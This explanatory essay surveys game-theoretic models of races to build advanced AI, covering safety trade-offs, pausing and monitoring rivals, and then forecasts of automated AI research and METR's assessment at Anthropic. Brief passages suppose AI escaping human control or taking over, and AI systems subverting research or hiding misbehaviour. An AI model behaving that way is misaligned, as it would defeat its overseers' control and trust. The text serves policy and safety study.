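The argument begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

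Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, so a very capable team can be too far ahead for a weak one to catch by taking risks.

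If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%. But it would also add a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. A team with capability 1.8 chooses 0.9 because it is probably ahead, while a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2 because it will probably lose and has little to protect. The more capable team still wins, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak.

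If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a team with capability 1.8 whose rival has 1.7 chooses a safety level of 0.1. If it chose any more, the rival could overtake it by abandoning safety. The same team would have chosen 0.9 if it had not known its rival's capability.

The next table shows the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

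| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter when each team knows only its own capability, but only to a little over half when capabilities are public. Private knowledge is dangerous when both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous when they are close in capability, which is more likely.

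The last row is an exception because public knowledge is safer there than private knowledge. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8. The follower could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.4, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of half of 0.8, or 0.4. A weak team that couldn't see the gap would still choose less safety.

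More teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be weak. In this case, with enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5% if µ is 6, but raises it from 19% to 44% if µ is 2.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

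Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two states and add luck. Their central quantity is decisiveness, which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If one state's score is higher by d, it wins with probability

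1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where m is decisiveness and e is here the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20.

When capabilities are public, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut corners. The next table shows the model's solution for an enmity of 1 when each state knows the other's capability.

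| Gap in capability | m = 5: leader's safety | m = 5: follower's safety | m = 5: risk of disaster | m = 20: leader's safety | m = 20: follower's safety | m = 20: risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 47% | 0.45 | 0.06 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.05 | 14% |

In this example, the risk falls because the leader can be more careful and is more likely to win, not because the follower becomes more careful when it learns that it is far behind. A follower that minded losing less could become more careful. With an enmity of 0.5 and m at 20, its safety would rise from 0.20 when level to 0.55 when one unit behind.

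The earlier warning about public knowledge holds only if the race is decisive enough. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. As luck becomes more important, rivals who know they are close quickly become cautious again, because cutting corners no longer helps them much, while states that know only their own capability do so more slowly. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

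The example is better evidence of where the warning fails than of how serious the danger is elsewhere. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% for these values when knowledge is either private or public, and 20% when there is no knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then cuts its safety further, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. If both states' safety counts equally, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75% with µ and enmity both at 1, no knowledge of capabilities and no luck.

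The Cold War illustrates how information about a rival can affect a race. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the United States that it was slightly behind. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress without offering proof, and the United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases support the idea that beliefs about a rival affect speed, but they provide much less evidence about how much safety either side gave up.

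### A near prize and a distant one

Competitors in these two models choose their level of safety once, so they can't respond to each other's conduct. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race with many rounds. Safe work is slower and costs more, but a player who is always unsafe risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Players earn something in every round, and whoever finishes first also takes a large prize.

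The model has three kinds of player: those who are always safe, those who are always unsafe, and reciprocators, who start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Players learn by imitation rather than by calculating an equilibrium. They tend to copy others who have earned more, so successful behaviour spreads through the population.

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the prize is 10,000, an always-unsafe player has a 75% chance of disaster, and nobody monitors safety. Suppose also that the earnings in each round are the same as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. The paper's formulas then give these average earnings per round, including the prize and the risk of disaster.

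| Player and rival | Prize 100 rounds away | Prize a million rounds away |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator against reciprocator | 51 | 1.0 |
| Reciprocator against unsafe player | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe player against reciprocator | 38 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe player against unsafe player | 19 | 0.5 |

Reciprocity fails when the prize is near. The unsafe player gains half a step in the first round. The reciprocator matches its speed from the next round but never catches up, and so loses the whole prize. In a population split evenly between the two types, unsafe players earn an average of about 29 a round and reciprocators 26, so unsafe behaviour spreads.

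When the prize is a million rounds away, it adds only about 0.01 a round, so losing it hardly matters. In earnings apart from the prize, the reciprocator is at a disadvantage for just one round. Reciprocators now average 1.5 and unsafe players 0.5.

When the prize is near and developers move at these speeds, everyone would be better off in a safe population if the risk of disaster were above 33%. But safe behaviour has the advantage over unsafe behaviour only if the risk is above 78%. In one simulation that included some monitoring, Han and colleagues found that 81% of players were always unsafe when the risk was 75%, and none were when it was 90%.

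The formulas somewhat overstate the advantage of reciprocity because they assume that a reciprocator bears none of the disaster risk, even when it copies an unsafe rival for almost the whole race. With a distant prize and no monitoring, reciprocity has the advantage over unsafe behaviour if the risk is above 25%. That threshold would be 50% if reciprocators bore the same risk as unsafe players for the same conduct. Reciprocity would still help, since players who are always safe have the advantage only if the risk is above 64%.

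In this model, recklessness depends on the size of the prize relative to the number of rounds, so a prize of 100 million would make a million-round race as reckless as the short one. Each race has a fixed length, and players don't change their behaviour as the finish approaches. The model therefore compares short races with long ones and doesn't show what happens as a single race nears its end.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Han and colleagues warn that advertising it as imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions. This is plausible, but the players in their model imitate past success and hold no forecasts, so the warning applies only if real developers act on their beliefs about how far away AGI is.

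### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources, such as money and computing power, between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

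They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only below a critical market size. Firms still race above that size, even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

An example shows why this can be rational. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, compared with −80 for losing to a rival. A firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, it would rather win.

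Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm may gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals should slow down in response. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down only partly when one lab restrains itself, and that restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

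The effect of extra competitors also depends on where the danger comes from. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which disaster occurs if activity crosses an unknown threshold. In this model, additional players make the race less reckless.

### Not knowing the rivals and not knowing the distance

A developer can be uncertain about its rivals' progress, the location of the finish line, or both. Armstrong and colleagues vary only what teams know about capability. Their model has no finish line, because the team with the highest score wins immediately. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, but the states in their model know how decisive the race is. In Han and colleagues' model, reciprocators see what their rivals did in the previous round, and the finish is a fixed number of rounds away. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the effects of market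 size and resources in a race where chance affects which firm finishes first.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real AI research resembles their safest case, where teams know nothing about capability. They argue that organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which route will work, so organisations effectively don't know their own ability to build it.

This combines ignorance about how hard AI is with ignorance about whose route will work, and the two have different effects. In their model, only the difference between the teams' scores matters. If AI is harder than expected by the same amount for everyone, all the scores fall and the gap stays the same. Two developers may therefore know which of them is ahead without knowing whether AGI is two or twenty years away. They are then in the public case, where a close race is very dangerous. Only doubt about whose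 route will work makes them ignorant of their relative position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues associate uncertainty about research with low decisiveness, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how much longer a bomb would take, and it sharply increased its spending.

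But the amount of uranium a bomb needs is the same for every country, so it is closer to a common target than to independent ones. In the earlier duel with a common target, a follower moving at the leader's speed never wins, however uncertain the distance. So uncertainty about the distance doesn't by itself make a small lead less decisive. The lead matters less if the follower can move faster, try a different route or get lucky.

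Sharing research also has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. If labs learn that they are nearly level but don't share their research, they can still compete for a lead. Gan notes that real releases fall short of immediate, full publication, because they come late and labs keep some research private.

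Ignorance about rivals may also affect agreements to slow down, though models give different results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a finding that a moratorium is stable in more cases when countries are less sure who is ahead. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, or deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is possible. The findings probably differ partly because a country unsure of its position has less reason to expect to win a race, while a firm that has agreed to go slowly needs to see that its rival is doing the same.

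## When the unknown line is a disaster

In the AI race models above, developers risk disaster by cutting back on safety. Progress itself may also be dangerous. At some unknown level of capability, AI might escape human control or let somebody build a deadly pathogen. The mathematics of an unknown finish line still applies, but now the competitors hope not to reach the line, and they can avoid it by stopping.

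As with a finish line, an exponentially distributed disaster threshold gives every new unit of progress the same hazard. Because all firms share the threshold, only the leader's progress risks crossing it. While the leader stands still, the firms face no risk of disaster but learn nothing new about where the threshold is. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) makes the same point about a decision-maker using up a resource with an unknown tipping point. Until reserves fall to a new low, there is no risk of crossing that point and no new information about where it is.

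In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop, and can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

### How far two firms go

Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10%, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by 6%. When both advance by a unit, each firm's profit grows by 4%, so both gain from stopping together if the disaster hazard is above 4% per unit. But a firm whose rival has stopped for good would gain the full 10% by continuing, so it stops only if the hazard is above 10%.

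If the hazard is between 4% and 10%, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Above 10%, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other does, so their aims no longer conflict, but they still have to coordinate.

The hazard may also rise as the firms advance. If they believe, as before, that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 units away, the hazard reaches 4% per unit after 15 units and 10% after 30. The firms would do best to stop together at 15, with a 37.5% chance that disaster has struck by then. If each can see at once when the other stops, both go on to 30 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 75%. They stop there because each knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same.

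For other kinds of profit, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology ends up between two limits. The upper limit is where a firm tied with its rival would stop if it thought the rival's technology would advance no further. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced beyond its starting technology.

The limits can differ when two firms split a market. Suppose each unit of progress raises the value of a firm's sales by 5%, and each unit of lead raises the ratio of its market share to its rival's by 10%. One more unit is again worth 10% in total to level firms, but little more than 5% to a firm far ahead, because it already has most of the market. With the same uniform threshold, the limits are 23 and 30 units, while firms that could agree to stop together would choose 20. In equilibrium, either both firms stop at 30, or one stops before the other and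 both stop short of 30.

Competition therefore pushes the technology too far, but only up to a limit. This conclusion depends on the hazard disappearing when development stops. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard instead stays at its peak level, so stopping only prevents it from rising further. If the hazard were constant, stopping would then have no effect on it, and neither firm would ever stop. This extension might describe a technology that remains dangerous to use, but it doesn't describe an unknown threshold, which is harmless until somebody crosses it.

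### When a stop takes time to notice

A firm may not find out immediately that its rival has stopped. This example uses the original profits, a constant hazard of 30% per unit, a speed of one unit a year and a discount rate of 10%. If the firms could see each other's decisions without delay, both would stop immediately. The table shows what different outcomes are worth to a firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit, when news of a stop arrives after a random delay.

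| Outcome | Average delay of 5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Neither ever stops | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Each firm would like both to stop, but would rather stop second. Once they have passed the point where they should have stopped, they are in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

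With these numbers, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 26 years. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news travels fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay. With a one-year delay, a firm gains about 0.9 years' profit by outlasting its rival but loses about 2.6 years' profit for every year that both keep racing, so holding out for long is unprofitable. A slow flow of news therefore does limited damage if each firm is sure that the other is willing to stop.

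### Doubt that the rival will ever stop

The danger is much greater if a firm suspects its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh model such a rival as irrational, but a firm that believed the hazard was below 10% would behave the same way.

Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 15% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The next table gives the expected value of four plans.

| Plan | Average delay of 5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
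|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now, if a willing rival would also stop now | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Wait for proof, if a willing rival would stop now | 3.26 | 3.43 | 3.63 |
| Stop first, if a willing rival would stop on finding out | 2.53 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Race forever, if the rival does too | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |

With a five-year delay, willing firms can stop together, because waiting for proof is worth slightly less than stopping now. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, since neither firm would stop first.

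Cutting the delay to 2.5 years makes the outcome worse. Each firm now prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so they can't stop together. Stopping first is still not worthwhile, so both race forever and disaster is certain.

Cutting the delay to one year makes it worthwhile to stop first, because a willing rival would soon notice and follow. Two willing firms are then no longer certain to race forever, but Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that they do so at most 52% of the time.

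Faster detection therefore undermines a simultaneous stop, because a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does. But the firm that stops first also loses less, which helps firms stop one after the other.

More trust helps a great deal. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and news takes a month on average to arrive, two willing firms race forever less than 1% of the time. But if those beliefs are accurate and the firms' types are independent, three-quarters of pairs contain at least one firm that will never stop. Those pairs are certain to end in disaster, however well the other firm can see what is happening.

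### Firms that can pause

Real firms can slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can choose any speed from zero to one unit a year and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions determine a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk. They improve at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. The firms know the threshold, but if the leader passes it, they don't know when disaster will strike.

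We assume for simplicity that the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. In the example, g is 0.5, profits respond to progress as before, and both firms start level at the threshold.

Profits grow by 2% a year without risk if both firms pace themselves to match safety, and by 4% a year if both race, but racing exposes them to the disaster hazard. When that hazard is below 2%, racing is worth more, and either firm can secure at least that value by racing alone, so pacing can't last.

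If a leader at the safety threshold slows to half speed while its rival always races, its profit rises by 5% a year from its own progress and falls by 6% from its rival's, a net loss of 1% without risk. If it keeps racing, it gains 4% minus the hazard. Slowing down is therefore better, and mutual racing breaks down, only if the hazard is above 5% a year.

Write α for the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and β for the effect of its rival's. The two cut-offs are

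(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 4% = 2%

(1 − g)α = 0.5 × 10% = 5%

Racing is the only equilibrium below 2%, and pacing is the only one above 5%. Between those cut-offs, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. If safety advanced at 0.8 units a year, the cut-offs would fall to 0.8% and 2%, because racing would offer less extra growth.

These results compare strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety currently stand. When firms can also respond to past conduct, Fudenberg and Koh prove that a low hazard makes racing the only outcome if firms discount the future heavily enough. In this example, this condition holds when the discount rate plus the hazard exceeds 34%.

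Even above the 5% cut-off, firms that are far ahead of safety may keep racing. In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, existing technology remains dangerous during a pause. With a hazard of 6% and a discount rate of 10%, level firms pause if they are up to 3.4 units above the threshold, a gap that safety would take almost seven years to close. If they are further ahead, the wait is too long to be worthwhile.

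The results also change if the hazard is not constant but starts at zero and rises steadily with the leader's distance above safety. Pacing then becomes possible when the hazard rises by at least 0.4 percentage points per unit of distance, and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when it rises by more than 1.4 points. Unlike the cut-offs for a constant hazard, these do not fall towards zero as the speed of safety approaches the firms' top speed, so racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research almost keeps up.

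### Hidden internal capability

An AI company's best internal system may be well ahead of anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. Rivals see nothing until deployment, so a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before they respond. The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last in the example, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 10%.

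| Disaster hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 4% | 12.5 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing attractive. The lags would be shorter if the rates of profit, risk and discounting were all higher than in this example. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator embedded in the firm, such as METR, which assesses AI systems.

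Faster observation can only help here, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can also hurt. This is probably because the firms here begin by pacing, so they detect a rival's betrayal. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms begin by racing and detect when a rival stops, so each has a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

The model also assumes that a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. That is doubtful for AI, because a company may use a new system for its own research long before releasing it.

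### Whether shared ruin cancels out

In both of these models, a high enough hazard gives firms a reason to stop or slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster has no such effect. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first takes the prize.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that the system is unsafe, which would cost each player 200. Deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so the player deploys even though it expects a loss. The expected disaster cost of 100 is the same either way, so deploying is better by 40 however bad the disaster would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

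With these numbers, a player would rather deploy than be beaten whenever the prize is above 20, but it expects a profit only if the prize is above 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from the disaster raises the top of this range to 420 and leaves the bottom at 20. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race despite a negative expected value for much the same reason.

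A worse disaster can even make a player hurry if the player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the rival's system is 60% likely to be unsafe, letting the rival go first is worth −120 instead of −100.

Tan's result depends on comparing only two outcomes, one where the player deploys and one where the rival does, with the same risk in both. The comparison leaves out the outcome where nobody deploys, which is worth zero. Tan acknowledges this. The model describes a race already under way, where the rival's acceleration is "the default", and Tan contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where holding fire can preserve the peace.

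This assumption matters because the size of the disaster becomes relevant again once waiting has some chance of preventing it. Suppose the rival might never deploy if the player waits. Waiting is then worth −100 times the probability that the rival deploys, which is better than −60 if that probability is below 60%. If the disaster's payoff were −400, that threshold would rise to 80%, and if it were −2,000, to 96%.

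*Racing to Ruin* contains a version of Tan's case. When the rival never stops, a firm that stops alone does worse than one that keeps racing, by 2.2 to 2.8 in the example above, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds at any hazard. A firm gains by stopping first only if the rival may notice and respond. The disagreement is therefore about how rivals behave, which can't be settled mathematically. Tan's assumption fits best in the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing will change its decision. It fits less well during years of development in which each side can watch the other. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution while the rival is still far from deployment.

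The two approaches also predict different effects from a "warning shot", a limited accident that shows how dangerous AI is. Tan expects a warning shot to leave the race unchanged unless it leads governments to change the players' payoffs. In the pacing example, learning that the hazard was 6% instead of 1% would move firms from a situation where only racing survives to one where only pacing does.

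Liability is one way to change the payoffs, because only the player that deploys has to pay. In Tan's example, a penalty of more than 80 for an unsafe deployment would make a player prefer to let its rival go first. To make players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together, the penalty would have to be 400, twice each player's loss from the disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post such a sum if the disaster were global ruin.

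In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a case where a firm bears some of the harm it causes. Two firms choose between deploying now and testing first. At moderate levels of risk, competition can push them into deploying too early, but when the system is likely enough to be unsafe, neither deploys early. Firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, so the result may not carry over to an irreversible disaster.

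The harm from a disaster can also deter a state that faces no liability, if pausing makes disaster less likely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose between pausing with full safety and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state pauses if its rival pauses when the harm is above one threshold, and pauses even if its rival races when the harm is above another. A state that is well ahead may still win while being careful, so its caution can prevent a disaster. But its rival may then race to overtake it.

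### If the hazard itself is unknown

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that firms know the hazard. If they don't, surviving may make them more confident, just as failing to find a prize made firms more pessimistic in the earlier models. This is an inference from the rules of probability, not a result from either paper.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 2% per unit, so the firms' initial estimate is 11%. After five units without disaster, the probability of the higher hazard falls to 29% and the estimate falls to 7.2%. In the original example, a firm whose rival has stopped will also stop only if the hazard is above 10%, so each firm would now keep going even if the other stopped.

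The firms' new estimate is reasonable on the evidence, but it could be badly wrong. If the hazard is 20%, they still have a 37% chance of getting through five units unharmed, and doing so would make them more willing to continue.

Safe progress doesn't always justify confidence, because under the uniform belief the hazard rises with every unit crossed safely. Two firms with the same safe record but different beliefs about the threshold could therefore disagree about whether to stop. Pausing would not settle the disagreement, because firms can learn where the threshold is only by going further.

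## What AI developers know about the distance, and what they have done

Forecasters and AI companies have published dates for several milestones on the way to runaway self-improvement, but the threshold may not coincide with any of those milestones. For example, progress could start to run away while people still do part of the work.

### Dates for different milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its estimates several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI could take over coding at a leading company. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast when it could take over AI research and then other office work. IFP, a US think tank, cites a simpler model by METR, the outside evaluator, for estimating the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

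| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
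| Near-complete automation | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |

The two November forecasts, in the middle rows, assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Company leaders have given similar dates. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away" (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026).

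These estimates can change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, saw a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, which they took to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

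The group's November methods put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it.

Other observers also reconsidered their views after the METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and that many others remained sceptical.

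### What developers can measure

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

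Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

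Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's rivals therefore learned that a large speed-up may be possible, but not how to achieve it. That possibility might encourage them, as a rival's success encourages the follower in Choi's race.

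Public models provide weaker evidence of acceleration. According to IFP, the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public results could be read as a steady trend with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, but thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading.

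A company can also ask how much faster its researchers work, but this is different from how much faster its models improve. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the two originally contributed equally and AI speeds up only the search for better methods, that search has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double.

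Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in the standard formula that Cotra uses, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

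The match is encouraging, but the calculation is sensitive to how much experiments matter. The same tripling would take 27 times as much labour if labour had half as much weight as computing power, and about five times as much if it had twice the weight. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overestimate their own speed-up.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track many measures together, because each one can mislead on its own. Their list includes:

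- how researchers divide their time
- how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour
- how the company divides its computing power
- how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems subvert the research process

Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare the speed-up in safety research with the speed-up in capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to automate because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that companies could report the commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors.

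These measures could show how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it, but not how hard the next improvements will be to find. Measurement is also becoming more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Why a speed-up does not locate the threshold

A developer could measure a doubling of progress without knowing whether it has crossed Burtsev's threshold, the point at which each improvement in AI starts to cause a larger one. A simple example, not taken from any of these sources, shows why.

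Suppose ordinary research produces one unit of improvement in each period, and every unit causes another half unit in the next period. The rate of progress climbs towards a limit of 2 units per period (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If every unit instead causes another 1.1 units, the rate grows without limit.

| Periods since the feedback began | Rate of progress if each unit causes 0.5 more | Rate of progress if each unit causes 1.1 more |
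|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.6 |

After one period, both rates fall within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The cases are easy to tell apart after three periods, but by then the second developer has been past the threshold for some time. The strength of the feedback may also change as research gets harder or AI takes over more of the work.

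Even a threshold defined by the speed of progress is hard to place. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, a company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and in it the company said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low but that a speedup above twofold was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July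 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. So people with access to good data could disagree about whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. The threshold for runaway self-improvement is even harder to locate, because it depends on what future improvements will do.

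### What companies have said and done

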